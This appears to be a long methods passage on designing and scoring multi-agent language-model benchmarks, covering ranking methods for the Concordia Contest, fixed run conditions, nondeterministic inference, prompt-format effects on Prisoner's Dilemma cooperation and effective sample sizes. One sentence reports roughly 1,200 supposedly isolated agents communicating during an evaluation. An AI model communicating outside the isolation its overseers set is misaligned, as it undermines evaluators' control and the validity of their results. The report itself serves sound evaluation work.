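In their general protocol, Smith and colleagues describe the contest's score as the proportion of players who cooperate, but in their account of the contest they describe it as each agent's own return. A language model called a *reward model* assigned these returns.

The choice can reverse a ranking, as it did in the one-day strike, because a free-rider can earn more than a loyal striker while lowering the proportion of cooperators. The proportion also gives everyone in a run the same score, so it doesn't reveal which player was responsible for a poor result.

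The contest apparently ranks agents by their individual returns. A high rank therefore shows that an agent did well for itself in scenarios meant to reward cooperation, but not necessarily that it cooperated more than the others. The reward model could also make the kinds of error described above, and Smith and colleagues don't report comparing its numbers with human scoring.

### Putting different scenarios on one scale

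The contest's organisers rescaled scores using min–max normalisation, which depends on the scores the designer counts as the lowest and highest possible in each scenario.

Maeve started with six apples that cost her 1 coin each, while Linnea had 5 coins and could resell apples for 2. Maeve's profit of 1 coin could receive any of these scores:

| Lowest profit | Highest profit | Maeve's score |
|---|---|---|
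| 0, if she sells nothing | 2, if Linnea never pays more than an apple is worth to her | 0.50 |
| 0, if she sells nothing | 4, if Linnea spends all 5 coins on one apple | 0.25 |
| −6, if she gives all her apples away | 4, if Linnea spends all 5 coins on one apple | 0.70 |

The limits can also change which agent ranks first overall. Suppose agent X earns 2 coins in the market and 1 in the strike, while agent Y earns nothing in the market and 3 in the strike. The strike's limits are 0 and 4. With market limits of 0 and 2, X averages 0.625 and Y averages 0.375. With market limits of −6 and 4, X averages 0.525 and Y averages 0.675. Widening the market's range brings the agents' market scores closer together, so the strike has more influence on the ranking.

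Smith and colleagues also replaced any score of minus infinity with the scenario's minimum, without explaining what produced such scores. If some came from crashes, a 0 could mean either a software failure or very poor bargaining. Publishing the raw scores and the limits would let readers check how much the results depend on these choices.

### Elo ratings

The contest's main ranking used Elo, a rating system devised for chess. It avoids normalisation by using only wins and losses. If agents $i$ and $j$ have ratings $r_i$ and $r_j$, the expected score of $i$ against $j$ is

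$$E_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. In the evaluation phase, the top entry, *megamind*, had a rating of 1588 and the second, *fluffyagent*, had 1577. The gap of 11 points gives *megamind* an expected score of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-11/400}} \approx 0.52$$

which is barely better than a coin toss. Against the baseline rational agent, rated 1477, its expected score was about 65 per cent. Even against the bottom entry, rated 1412, it was only 73 per cent. The published ratings have no error bars, so the order of neighbouring agents deserves little confidence.

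*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) describes two weaknesses of Elo. First, near-copies of an agent can distort everyone's ratings. In the paper's example, A beats B 55 per cent of the time, B beats C 52 per cent of the time, and A beats C 90 per cent of the time. With ten copies of B in the pool, the Elo ratings imply that A has only a 63 per cent chance of beating C. Deviation ratings, described earlier, are one way to deal with copies. Second, a single number per agent cannot represent a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

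### Treating scenarios as voters

Lanctot and colleagues propose treating each scenario as a voter that ranks the agents by their scores in that scenario. The scores don't need to be normalised, because the method never compares scores from different scenarios.

Suppose nine scenarios rank three agents as follows: four put them in the order A, B, C; three in the order B, C, A; and two in the order C, A, B. Then A beats B by 6 scenarios to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4. The agents form a cycle, and four ranking methods give four different answers:

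| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elo | Fits one rating per agent to all the wins and losses | A and B tie, with 10 wins each; C is last, with 7 |
| Copeland | Gives a point for each opponent beaten in a majority of scenarios, and half a point for a tie | All three tie on 1 point |
| Ranked Pairs | Accepts head-to-head results from the largest margin down, skipping any that would complete a cycle | A, B, C |
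| Maximal lotteries | Gives each agent a probability, such that no single agent beats the mixture on average | A 5/9, C 3/9, B 1/9 |

Ranked Pairs first accepts B's win over C, by a margin of 5, and then A's win over B, by 3. It skips C's win over A, by 1, because that would complete the cycle. For the lottery, the margins serve as payoffs in a game where two players each name an agent. Naming A wins 3 points against B and loses 1 point against C. If the opponent names agents with the probabilities in the table, naming A averages $3 \times \tfrac{1}{9} - 1 \times \tfrac{3}{9} = 0$ points, as does naming B or C. To rank a larger field, the lottery method removes the agents in the winning lottery and repeats the calculation with the rest.

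Copeland, Ranked Pairs and maximal lotteries all put an agent first if it beats every other agent head to head. Adding near-copies of an agent can change a Copeland ranking, but the other two methods resist this. Maximal lotteries also guarantee that an agent that comes first in two separate sets of scenarios comes first when the sets are combined.

Some evidence suggests that voting can work better than Elo for games with negotiation. Lanctot and colleagues used about 28,000 human games of Diplomacy, a seven-player game of alliances and betrayals, to predict the finishing order in 3,000 others. Copeland's voting method made the smallest errors, significantly smaller than Elo's, but Borda, another voting method, did worse than Elo. Voting also discards useful information about the size of wins and losses. Few people would choose to deploy an agent that wins narrowly in eight scenarios and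 does disastrously in six, but it ranks above its rival under all three methods in the table.

### How the contest's order changed

Smith and colleagues ranked the 25 entries and the rational agent by several methods. The next table shows some of the results, where "=" marks a tie. "Single runs" is an experimental version of maximal lotteries that uses individual runs instead of averaging them first. The last two columns come from the final, in which the leading agents played one another.

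| Agent | Elo | Maximal lotteries | Copeland | "Ranked Pairs" | Single runs | Final: Elo | Final: voting methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *megamind* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1= | 2= | 6 | 4 |
| *fluffyagent* | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| *super_agent* | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1= | 4= | 4 | 5 |
| *taehun_cgcal* | 4 | 4 | 2= | 8 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| *hgyun_loss_aversion* | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4= | 3 | 3 |
| *xaurish_v2v* | 7 | 3 | 2= | 6= | 9 | – | – |
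| Rational agent | 16 | 15= | 14= | 14 | 16= | 5 | 6 |

In the final, the same three agents ranked highest under every method. Smith and colleagues write that the top three consistently emerged as the strongest across all the methods, but in the evaluation phase only *megamind* stayed in the top two under every method. The agent ranked second by Elo was fifth by maximal lotteries, and the agent ranked third by Elo was sixth by Copeland. The maximal-lottery scores for second to fourth place are 17.43, 17.31 and 17.25. The decimal parts are lottery probabilities, and they show that these three agents formed a cycle like the one between A, B and C.

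*taehun_cgcal*, the agent that looked for common ground, won the final. Smith and colleagues say that it was never in the top five during the evaluation phase, but in their own tables it ranks fourth by both Elo and maximal lotteries, and joint second by Copeland.

The winner's eighth place by Ranked Pairs is doubtful, because that table is probably mislabelled. *megamind* beat all 25 other agents in the Copeland table, so Ranked Pairs computed from the same results would have put it alone in first place, but the published table has it tied with *super_agent*. The table's scores also add up to 325, the number of pairs among 26 agents, as Copeland scores always do. They are probably Copeland scores calculated from different data, perhaps from single runs, since the text describes the table as showing results without averaging. If so, the winner dropped from second to eighth because of how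 the organisers combined the runs, not because of the voting method.

The paper gives the number of finalists as five in some places and six in others. The tables for the final have six rows, for the top five entries by Elo and the rational agent. Qualifying by Elo affected who reached the final. Under Copeland, *xaurish_v2v* would have replaced *super_agent*. Under the single-run method, *taehun_cgcal*, the eventual winner, would have placed thirteenth and missed the final.

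In the final, the same three agents ranked highest under every method, but *megamind* came fourth under the voting methods and last under Elo, below the rational agent. The same games can produce both results. An agent that narrowly beats two weak opponents and loses almost every game to three strong ones has two head-to-head victories, enough for fourth place in a Copeland ranking, but its few wins overall give it a low Elo rating. *megamind* was designed to choose a personality to counter its opponents, and its fall from first place may mean that it played better against the organisers' players than against the other finalists.

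An organiser can choose the ranking method before seeing any results, which removes the temptation to pick one that favours a particular entry. If the organiser also publishes every agent's score in every run, anyone can check whether a different method would have produced a different winner.

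## Keeping conditions the same from run to run

Any ranking method needs scores from the same test. Suppose one agent plays Maeve on Monday and earns 2 coins, and a rival plays her on Thursday and earns 1. If the company that hosts Linnea's model updated it on Wednesday, the update alone may explain the difference.

### What to fix and what to record

A designer should keep the conditions below the same for every candidate, or at least record them for every run. *Tokens* are the short pieces of text, often whole words, that a language model reads and writes. *Temperature* controls how readily the model picks less likely tokens, and *top-p* restricts the model to the most likely ones.

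| Condition | What to fix or record |
|---|---|
| Models | The exact version behind every agent, co-player, game master and judge, or a stored copy of the weights |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, top-p, maximum length of a reply |
| Prompts and personas | The full text as sent, including its layout |
| Memory | How many past events a player reads, and in what form |
| Turn order | One fixed order, or the same random orders for every candidate |
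| Limits | Model calls per turn, tokens per call, time allowed |
| Unreadable replies | How often the program asks again, and what it does if that fails |
| Simulator and scorer | Versions of the code, the game master's rules and the judge's instructions |

The rule for handling unreadable replies can change a score without anyone noticing. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models play the Prisoner's Dilemma. If a model's reply was still unreadable after one retry, the program recorded a defection. A model that often garbles its formatting would therefore look selfish, so a benchmark should count unreadable replies separately.

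Designers cannot always fix the sampling settings. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature or top-p a user sends. Griptape's *anthropic_utils*, the documentation for a software library, describes the same behavior in later versions of Opus and in Sonnet from version 5.0. A benchmark's settings file might still list a temperature of 0.3 that has no effect, so the log should record which settings the model accepted.

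### One model for every entrant

Holding everything constant would leave nothing to compare, so a designer has to decide what may differ between candidates. In the Concordia Contest, only the scaffold could. Smith and colleagues write an agent's policy as

$$\pi \equiv \text{LLM}(f(o))$$

where $o$ is what the agent observes, $f$ is the scaffold that turns it into a prompt, and LLM is the shared model, Gemma 2 9B. The scaffold could call the model more than once, but the rules limited the number of calls per step and the size of each input and output. They also barred agents from using plug-ins or outside databases during the evaluation.

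The organisers wanted every agent in the same "weight category". Without a limit, a team could have its agent write twenty possible offers to Linnea, predict her answer to each and send the best one. That might be a good way to bargain, but the agent's score would partly reflect how much computing the team could use. The limit also capped the time and cost of the evaluation. With newer models, a limit on calls alone would be too weak, because a model can write thousands of tokens of private reasoning in a single call. The token limit should include that reasoning.

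Many leaderboards do the reverse: they fix the scaffold and compare models. The two designs answer different questions, and neither answer settles the other. In this invented example, one scaffold makes a plan before every offer and the other simply asks the model for its next action:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Planning scaffold | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Plain scaffold | 0.40 | 0.65 |

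The planning scaffold would rank first in a contest run on the small model and second in the same contest run on the large model. A leaderboard of models would show the large model ahead by 0.10 with the planning scaffold and by 0.25 with the plain one. Only the full table shows that planning raises the small model's score and lowers the large model's.

Filling in such a table takes a lot of computing power. Smith and colleagues had limited computing power, so they reported results for only one model. An organiser with similar limits could still rerun the top few scaffolds on a second model. The contest let teams use most other language models while developing their agents, so some scaffolds may have suited a different model better than the one they were finally run on.

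### What a seed controls

Simulated worlds need random events, such as which merchant arrives first or which pub closes. A program gets them from a *pseudo-random number generator*, a formula whose output looks random but depends entirely on a starting value called the *seed*. If two agents play Maeve with the same seed, both start with the same bruised apples and meet the same buyers in the same order, so neither gets an advantage from a richer Linnea.

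The seed does not affect what Linnea's model writes. The scenario's program sends a prompt to the company that hosts the model, and the company's computers choose the tokens with their own random draws. Two runs with the same seed therefore start identically but can differ as soon as Linnea first replies.

Runs can also diverge because of a flaw in the scenario's code. Suppose one random number generator supplies the numbers for all events in order, and Maeve's agent makes an extra offer that uses up a number. Every later event then gets the number meant for the one after it, and the pub that closed on Tuesday in the rival's run stays open in hers. A programmer can prevent this by giving each event its own seed, based on the run, the day and the type of event.

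Replacing the language models with fixed rules lets the seed determine the entire run. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) did this in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, which simulates a market where AI companies compete on benchmarks. They ran the rule-based version with 50 seeds per condition and the model-driven version with 10, matching the seeds across conditions. The main effect had the same direction in both versions for 12 of 13 simulated benchmarks. A rule-based version of Fruitville would help a designer tell whether an odd result comes from the market's rules or from the models playing in it.

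### Why temperature zero is not enough

A common attempt at repeatability is to set the temperature to zero. A language model gives each possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the temperature $T$ turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 1. Software treats $T = 0$ as an instruction to always pick that token, with no random draw. If "quarter" scores 2.001 and "half" scores 2.000, Maeve asks for one and a quarter coins.

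The scores themselves can vary slightly, however. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. If each result is rounded to three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A language model adds a very large number of terms for every token. If adding them in a different order lowers the score for "quarter" by 0.002, Maeve asks for one and a half.

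The order changes because a server processes several customers' requests together, in a *batch*, and splits up its sums differently depending on the size of the batch. Maeve's price can therefore depend on how many other customers are using the service. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a blog post from September 2025, identified batching as the main reason that hosted models give different answers at temperature zero. It also found that servers without graphics chips have the same problem (quoted in Willison, 2025). An older explanation blamed parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) calls that incomplete, since a calculation can be repeatable for a given batch and still depend on which batch a request joins.

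Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured how far such differences spread in *LLM-42*. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer 350 requests one at a time, then sent the same requests to a server that batched them. The two answers to each request commonly began with hundreds of identical tokens, and some matched for all 512. But after the first different token, most pairs diverged immediately. In a simulation, the difference also spreads to the other players because they read and respond to the altered reply.

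Rounding also matters at higher temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that rounding shifts the probabilities from which a model samples, so a service could return a different reply even if it fixed its sampling seed.

### The price of identical output

Someone who runs a model on their own computers can remove this variation by performing every sum in the same order, whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports tests of this method in SGLang, a program for running language models. In normal mode, 50 trials of one prompt produced up to 18 different outputs, while every test in deterministic mode produced only one.

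The method is slow because it gives up the shortcuts that make batches efficient. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports a slowdown of about 61.5 per cent for Thinking Machines Lab's first version and about 34 per cent for SGLang's. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode could slow inference by as much as 56 per cent. A server handling eleven ordinary requests produced 931 tokens a second, but when one of the eleven required deterministic output, the whole batch slowed to 415.

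LLM-42 generates text at full speed, recalculates it in fixed-size blocks, and goes back to the last matching token if it finds a difference. More than half of requests needed no correction. The overhead depends on the share of requests that must be repeatable, which suits a company with many kinds of customer. The savings would be smaller for a benchmark in which every reply must be repeatable.

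*DiFR* (2025) notes that even then, the guarantee holds only while the model, the software and the type of chip stay the same. Some models also send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, and the choice of parts can depend on the other requests in the batch.

For most benchmarks, saving every prompt and reply is more practical than making the models' output deterministic. Anyone can then replay a run from the log, check its arithmetic or try a new judge without calling the players' models again. Deterministic output is most useful for finding bugs. It adds little to a ranking, because fifty identical runs provide no more evidence about an agent than one run does.

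### How a reformatted persona changed cooperation

A prompt is much easier to keep the same than the output, but the choice of prompt can have a far larger effect than rounding. Ye and colleagues tested the effect of prompt choice with a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, the two players earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing. They used DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, each from a different company. Each condition had 30 runs at a temperature of 0.3 and a top-p of 0.95, and the conditions they compared used the same simulation seeds.

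Ye and colleagues gave every player the same persona, a strategic participant who maximises long-term payoff, looks for patterns to exploit in the opponent's behaviour and adjusts its strategy to gain an advantage. They wrote it as two sentences of prose, as a bulleted list and as a small table. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated in 98.2 per cent of rounds with the prose and 23.0 per cent with the list, a drop of 75.2 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 62.0 to 88.3). With the list, each player earned an average of 1.48 points a round less, a loss equal to about half of what it would earn if both always cooperated.

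Claude Haiku 4.5 reacted about as strongly, but DeepSeek V3.2 hardly changed: its largest shift between any two formats was 7.7 points. A designer who had checked only DeepSeek might have concluded that layout doesn't matter.

The list changes the wording of the description as well as its layout, turning it into a series of short commands. For instance, the prose tells the player to adjust its strategy to gain advantage "while staying competitive", and the list splits this into two lines. But the table uses nearly the same phrases as the list, and it lowered GPT-5.2's cooperation by only 1.2 points. Neither the layout nor the wording alone obviously explains the results, so a designer could hardly have predicted them from the prompts.

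Ye and colleagues also measured whether interaction between models makes such a change larger. They had each model play four scripted opponents: one that always cooperates, one that always defects, one that chooses at random, and *tit-for-tat*, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. For two versions of the persona, let $\Delta_o$ be the change in the model's cooperation rate against scripted opponent $o$, and let $\Delta_{\text{LLM}}$ be the change when two copies of the model play each other. Then

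$$S^{\text{fixed}} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{o} |\Delta_o|, \qquad S^{\text{LLM}} = |\Delta_{\text{LLM}}|, \qquad A = S^{\text{LLM}} - S^{\text{fixed}}$$

A positive $A$ means the rewrite changes cooperation more when models play each other than when they play the scripts (*amplification*), and a negative $A$ means it changes cooperation less (*attenuation*). For GPT-5.2, switching from prose to the list changed cooperation by an average of 27.1 points against the scripts and 75.2 points against a copy of itself, so $A = 0.752 - 0.271 = 0.481$.

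| Model | Prose to list: change in cooperation between copies | Prose to list: $A$ | Prose to table: change in cooperation between copies | Prose to table: $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 points | 0.481 | −1.2 points | −0.578 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 points | 0.462 | −14.3 points | −0.286 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 points | 0.287 | −36.0 points | 0.286 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 points | −0.088 | −7.7 points | 0.022 |

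DeepSeek's 0.022 is too close to zero to count as amplification. Retaliation is a likely cause of the large positive values. If the list makes one player defect in the second round, its copy reads about the defection in the third and may defect in return, and soon the history both players read is full of defections. But $A$ does not isolate this process, because both players had the new persona in the games between copies and only one did in the scripted games. Some of the difference therefore comes from changing two players instead of one.

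GPT-5.2's results for the table show the risk of testing prompts only on scripted players. Against the scripts, the table changed the model's cooperation by an average of 58.9 points, more than twice as much as the list did. A designer relying on those tests would have chosen the list as the safer rewrite. But in games between copies of the model, the list changed cooperation enormously, while the table changed it hardly at all.

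Other changes mostly had smaller effects. Describing the game in moral terms, as a choice between fairness and exploitation, raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 points over a standard description. Changing how players saw the game's history moved it by at most 6.2 points. Cooperation cannot exceed 100 per cent, so it was at most 80.7 per cent under the standard description. Yet the same prose persona had produced 98.2 per cent in the persona experiment, where the game's instructions were worded slightly differently. Either the difference in wording changed cooperation by at least 17 points, or some other setting changed between the two experiments.

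In a second simulation, 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation posted and replied on a social network for 15 rounds. When their profiles changed from a list to prose, GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action 99.7 per cent of the time, but they often replied to different agents. Replies and reposts across opinion groups rose by 5.15 percentage points with GPT-5.2 and fell by 7.35 points with DeepSeek V4 Flash. A benchmark that logged only the type of each action would have missed nearly all of GPT-5.2's change.

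### When the prompt decides the ranking

If a benchmark uses the same prose persona in every run, its results may be easy to repeat but still depend on an arbitrary choice of format. A model that cooperated in 60 per cent of rounds under every format would rank below GPT-5.2 on a cooperation leaderboard that used the prose persona and above it on one that used the list version. More runs would make each ranking more precise, but the two would still differ.

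To find out whether this is happening, an organiser can score the agents under several wordings that mean the same thing. Suppose agents X and Y get these results:

| Agent | Prose | List | Table | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Y | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

X has the higher mean and wins under two of the three formats, but Y is more consistent. Publishing all the columns lets readers who know which format their own system will use choose between X and Y on that basis. If an organiser can publish only one number, the mean is fairer than any single column.

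In a contest of scaffolds, the organiser should vary only the text they supply, such as the characters' life histories and the game master's descriptions. The prompts inside a scaffold are part of the entry, so if they work with one format of life history and fail with another, the test should reveal that weakness.

### Auditing a benchmark within a budget

Ye and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist called TRAILS, the Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations. It separates changes to how a simulation presents information from changes to the simulated system itself. The first group has five categories, which in Fruitville might include:

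- **Format:** Maeve's profile as prose, a list or a table.
- **Order of instructions:** the market's rules before or after her profile.
- **Wording:** "buyer" or "customer".
- **History:** past offers as a transcript or a table.
- **Sequence:** which of two otherwise identical messages she reads first.

The second group has eight categories, including the underlying model, the length of memory, the rules for who can talk to whom, and population size. TRAILS leaves out scoring, so a benchmark's designer has to add the judge and the ranking method. The designer also has to add swaps of the model behind the game master.

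An audit of the claim that agent A sells better than agent B would then follow the five steps of what Ye and colleagues call a Social Simulation Audit Card:

1. State the claim and how far it is meant to apply.
2. List the possible changes and decide which of them ought to matter. The number of rival sellers matters in real bargaining, while bullet points in a profile do not.
3. Before running anything, write down the alternatives, the number of runs and the result that would uphold the claim, such as A staying at least 0.05 ahead under every wording.
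4. Report how large A's lead is under each alternative, with its uncertainty.
5. Narrow the claim to fit the results.

If A stays ahead throughout, the claim is *robust*. If A wins only when there are few rivals, the claim is *scope-limited* and can still be made if that condition is stated. If the order reverses when the profile is written as a list, the claim is *implementation-sensitive*. If the results are too few or too imprecise to tell, the audit is *inconclusive*. Ye and colleagues judged the audit of their own social-network simulation inconclusive because they had measured how much the network's structure changed but had not set a threshold for what counted as an echo chamber.

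Testing every combination of choices is impractical. Five choices with three versions each give 243 combinations, and 30 runs of each would take 7,290 runs per agent. An earlier position paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), suggests how to choose what to test. It recommends starting with the choices that could most directly produce the claimed result, so a claim about cooperation calls for varying the persona before the memory format. It also recommends trying several reasonable versions of each choice, since a single alternative may happen to be harmless, as the table was for copies of GPT-5.2. Claims about language models in general should be tested on more than one family of models. The paper also argues that the amount of checking should depend on the claim, with less needed for an exploratory result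 than for one meant to guide policy.

Their two papers show why a designer shouldn't simply borrow someone else's list of harmless settings. In the position paper, showing GPT-5.2 agents ten posts instead of five significantly strengthened the echo chamber, while changing how often agents were active had no significant effect. In the later paper, how often GPT-5.2 agents were active had a significant effect, and the number of posts did not. Details of the set-up or the hosted model may have changed in between.

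Changing one choice at a time takes 11 conditions, or 330 runs per agent, far fewer than testing every combination, but it misses effects that appear only when two choices change together. An organiser who already plans 300 runs per agent can instead draw a random combination of wordings for each run and give every agent the same 300 draws. Each version of each choice then appears in about 100 runs, so the organiser can estimate its average effect without extra runs, and the final ranking no longer depends on one wording. If a choice matters, the organiser can focus further runs on it and on the agents whose scores are close enough for it to change their order.

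## How many runs are needed, and what counts as one observation

Suppose the eight merchants in each run of a Fruitville market are all copies of the agent under test. After eight runs, a researcher has the earnings of 64 merchants. The precision of the average earnings depends on whether these count as 64 observations, 8, or some number in between.

Two merchants' results are independent if knowing one doesn't help predict the other. Results from merchants in the same market may easily not be independent. If Maeve cuts her price on the first morning, the other sellers may cut theirs in response, and by evening all eight have earned little. In another run, nobody starts a price war and all eight do well. Knowing how Maeve did therefore helps predict how the others in her run did, so their results add less information than those of merchants from separate runs.

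### Effective sample size

The usual correction needs the *within-run correlation*, $r$. At $r = 0$, agents in the same run are no more alike than agents from different runs. At $r = 1$, everyone in a run gets the same result. If there are $N$ agents in total and $m$ in each run, they carry as much information about the average as this many independent agents:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)r}$$

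The formula comes from the variance of an average. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), a study of people's ratings of language models, gives this variance as $(\sigma^2/m)\,[1 + (m-1)r]$ for $m$ correlated observations. If the observations were independent, the variance would be $\sigma^2/m$, so correlation multiplies it by the factor in brackets.

For 8 runs of 8 merchants with $r = 0.5$, the effective sample size is $64/4.5$, or about 14. A researcher who treated all 64 merchants as independent would report a standard error less than half as large as it should be.

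| Within-run correlation | Effective sample size of 64 merchants in 8 runs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 64 |
| 0.1 | 38 |
| 0.5 | 14 |
| 1 | 8 |

Doubling the number of runs doubles the effective sample size, but adding merchants to each run increases it only a little. At $r = 0.5$, eight runs give an effective sample size of at most 16 independent merchants, however many merchants each run has.

Some simulations have only one result per run. *ODD+LLM* (2026), a reporting standard for simulations with language-model agents, includes a repeat of an experiment in which 24 agents earn points by choosing the same letter as their partner. Each group settles on one of two letters. In one set of 20 runs, 35 per cent of the groups settled on M. With 20 observations, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 18 to 57 per cent, so the letters may well be equally popular. Treating the 480 agents as separate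 observations would narrow the interval to between 31 and 39 per cent and make the preference for the other letter look certain. Under *ODD+LLM*, researchers should therefore state both the number of runs and the unit they used to calculate the variance.

The same mistake can happen when agents don't interact. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, uses 225 short stories and asks about each one 30 times. At a temperature of zero, the models nearly always gave the same answer each time they were asked about a story. Treating the 6,750 answers as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

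Researchers with little computing power sometimes run a simulation once and estimate uncertainty from the agents in it. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) did this for most of its conditions. The resulting interval reflects how much the agents differed within that run, but not how much results would differ between runs. Where the study had several runs, it used a *cluster bootstrap*, which draws runs at random with replacement, then draws agents within each chosen run. Repeating this many times shows how much the average varies. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) avoided relying on a single run by running its simulated technology forum 30 times.

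Separate runs are independent only if nothing passes between them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an outside evaluator of AI systems, describes roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents that communicated during an OpenAI evaluation.

### An experiment with identical agents

*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) tests how conversation affects agents that start out the same. In each run of its experiment, SocCogEval, eight copies of Qwen3-122B had to divide a budget among five uses. The budget was a $10 million community grant in the Greenfield scenario and $5 million to help a company's workforce adapt to AI in the Riverton scenario. Each copy had a private brief. One version of the Greenfield brief stressed education, and the other stressed green space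 and mental health.

In the main condition, agents were split into two groups of four, each with a different brief. They talked in pairs for 30 rounds, only with members of their own group. In a second condition, agents had the same briefs but no conversations. In a third, each agent made as many model calls as the talking agents did, but used them to reason privately about the budget. The prompts forbade these agents to address, quote or imagine another person.

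Before and after, every agent filled in the BFI-10, a personality questionnaire with ten items that have nothing to do with budgets. Agents rate each item from 1 to 5, and pairs of items give scores for five factors, such as extraversion and agreeableness. An agent's *drift* is the sum of the changes in its factor scores, ignoring their direction:

$$d = \sum_{f=1}^{5} \left| s_f^{\text{after}} - s_f^{\text{before}} \right|$$

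Averaging the drift of the eight agents gives one number per run.

| What the agents did after reading their briefs | Runs per scenario | Mean drift, Greenfield | Mean drift, Riverton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talked for 30 rounds | 8 | 1.680 | 1.625 |
| Reasoned alone for 30 rounds | 5 | 1.450 | 1.425 |
| Nothing | 5 | 0.762 | 0.713 |

The agents that talked drifted more than those that did nothing, by a total of 0.917 points in Greenfield ($p = 0.0008$) and 0.912 in Riverton ($p = 0.0039$). The difference is small, about 0.18 points per factor on a five-point scale. Each factor score averages two answers, so the total equals moving about two of the ten answers by one point each.

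The idle agents drifted because the model answered the questionnaire at temperature 0.7, which makes some answers change by chance. When Zheng and colleagues asked the same questions at temperature zero, the idle agents' answers did not change, and the differences grew to 1.227 and 1.094. The effect also depends on the model. In a repeat with other models, the Greenfield difference was 1.645 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and only 0.112 for GPT-4.1 mini.

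### Did conversation make the agents dependent?

Zheng and colleagues call the comparison between talking and idle agents "pure interaction". But the talking agents also produced 30 rounds of text that they could draw on later, which might change a model's answers even without other agents. Comparing the solo agents with the idle agents tests this possibility. The solo agents drifted more than the idle agents by 0.688 in Greenfield and 0.713 in Riverton, about three quarters of the difference that the paper attributes to interaction.

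Talking added a further 0.230 and 0.200, but neither difference was statistically significant ($p = 0.143$ and $0.392$). The confidence intervals run from slightly below zero to about 0.5, so talking may have added nothing or as much as half a point. The solo condition matched the talking condition only in the number of model calls. The earlier runs had not saved token counts, so the solo agents may have written more or less text than the agents that talked.

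A more basic problem with the paper's title is that drift and dependence are different things. Dependence means that agents in the same run end up more alike than agents from different runs. If every merchant drinks strong coffee alone before the market opens, they may all become more talkative, but knowing one merchant's mood still doesn't help predict another's. On the questionnaire, the within-run correlations were −0.079 and 0.034 for agents that talked, and 0.129 and 0.043 for idle agents, so the highest value came from agents that never spoke to anyone. All four figures are far below the 0.5 in the merchants' example, which is an illustration and not a typical value.

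The questionnaire therefore does not show that conversation made the agents dependent. The run is still the right unit of analysis because Zheng and colleagues applied each condition to a whole run, so anything peculiar to that run, such as a change on the server, could affect all eight agents. The correlations are also imprecise, since each comes from only five or eight runs, and they could miss similarity within a group because each run mixed two groups that had different briefs and never met.

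The agents' statements about the budget are better evidence of dependence. Zheng and colleagues measured how much more vocabulary agents shared with members of their own group than with the other group. In a version without briefs, this gap grew between rounds 5 and 30 from 0.027 to 0.109 in Greenfield and from 0.019 to 0.061 in Riverton. Among solo agents it stayed flat or fell. The agents without briefs started out identical, so their conversations probably led each group to develop its own vocabulary.

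Benchmarks usually score outcomes such as prices or wages, which depend more directly on the agents' conversation than answers to a personality questionnaire do. In a strike that needs three of five workers, one worker's decision can change what everybody earns. Agents' outcomes can also be negatively correlated. If buyers have a fixed amount to spend, a sale by one merchant leaves less for the others, and the formula for independent agents then overstates the uncertainty of the average.

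Treating each run as one observation handles all these cases without an estimate of $r$. If several copies of the focal agent take part, their average is the run's score. If two candidates compete in the same run, the difference between their scores is one observation. When every run has the same number of agents, counting runs instead of agents leaves the overall average unchanged and changes only its uncertainty. In Riverton, for instance, the talking agents drifted more than idle agents without briefs. Zheng and colleagues found $p = 0.002$ for this difference when they counted agents and $p = 0.0545$ when they counted runs.

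### Exact permutation tests

With only a few runs, many standard tests depend on assumptions about how the scores are distributed. An *exact permutation test* does not need these assumptions. It starts from the idea that if a condition makes no difference, its label could equally well have gone to any of the runs:

1. Calculate the difference between the two conditions' averages.
2. Reassign the labels in every possible way, and recalculate the difference each time.
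3. Count the share of these arrangements that give a difference at least as large as the real one, in either direction. That share is the $p$-value.

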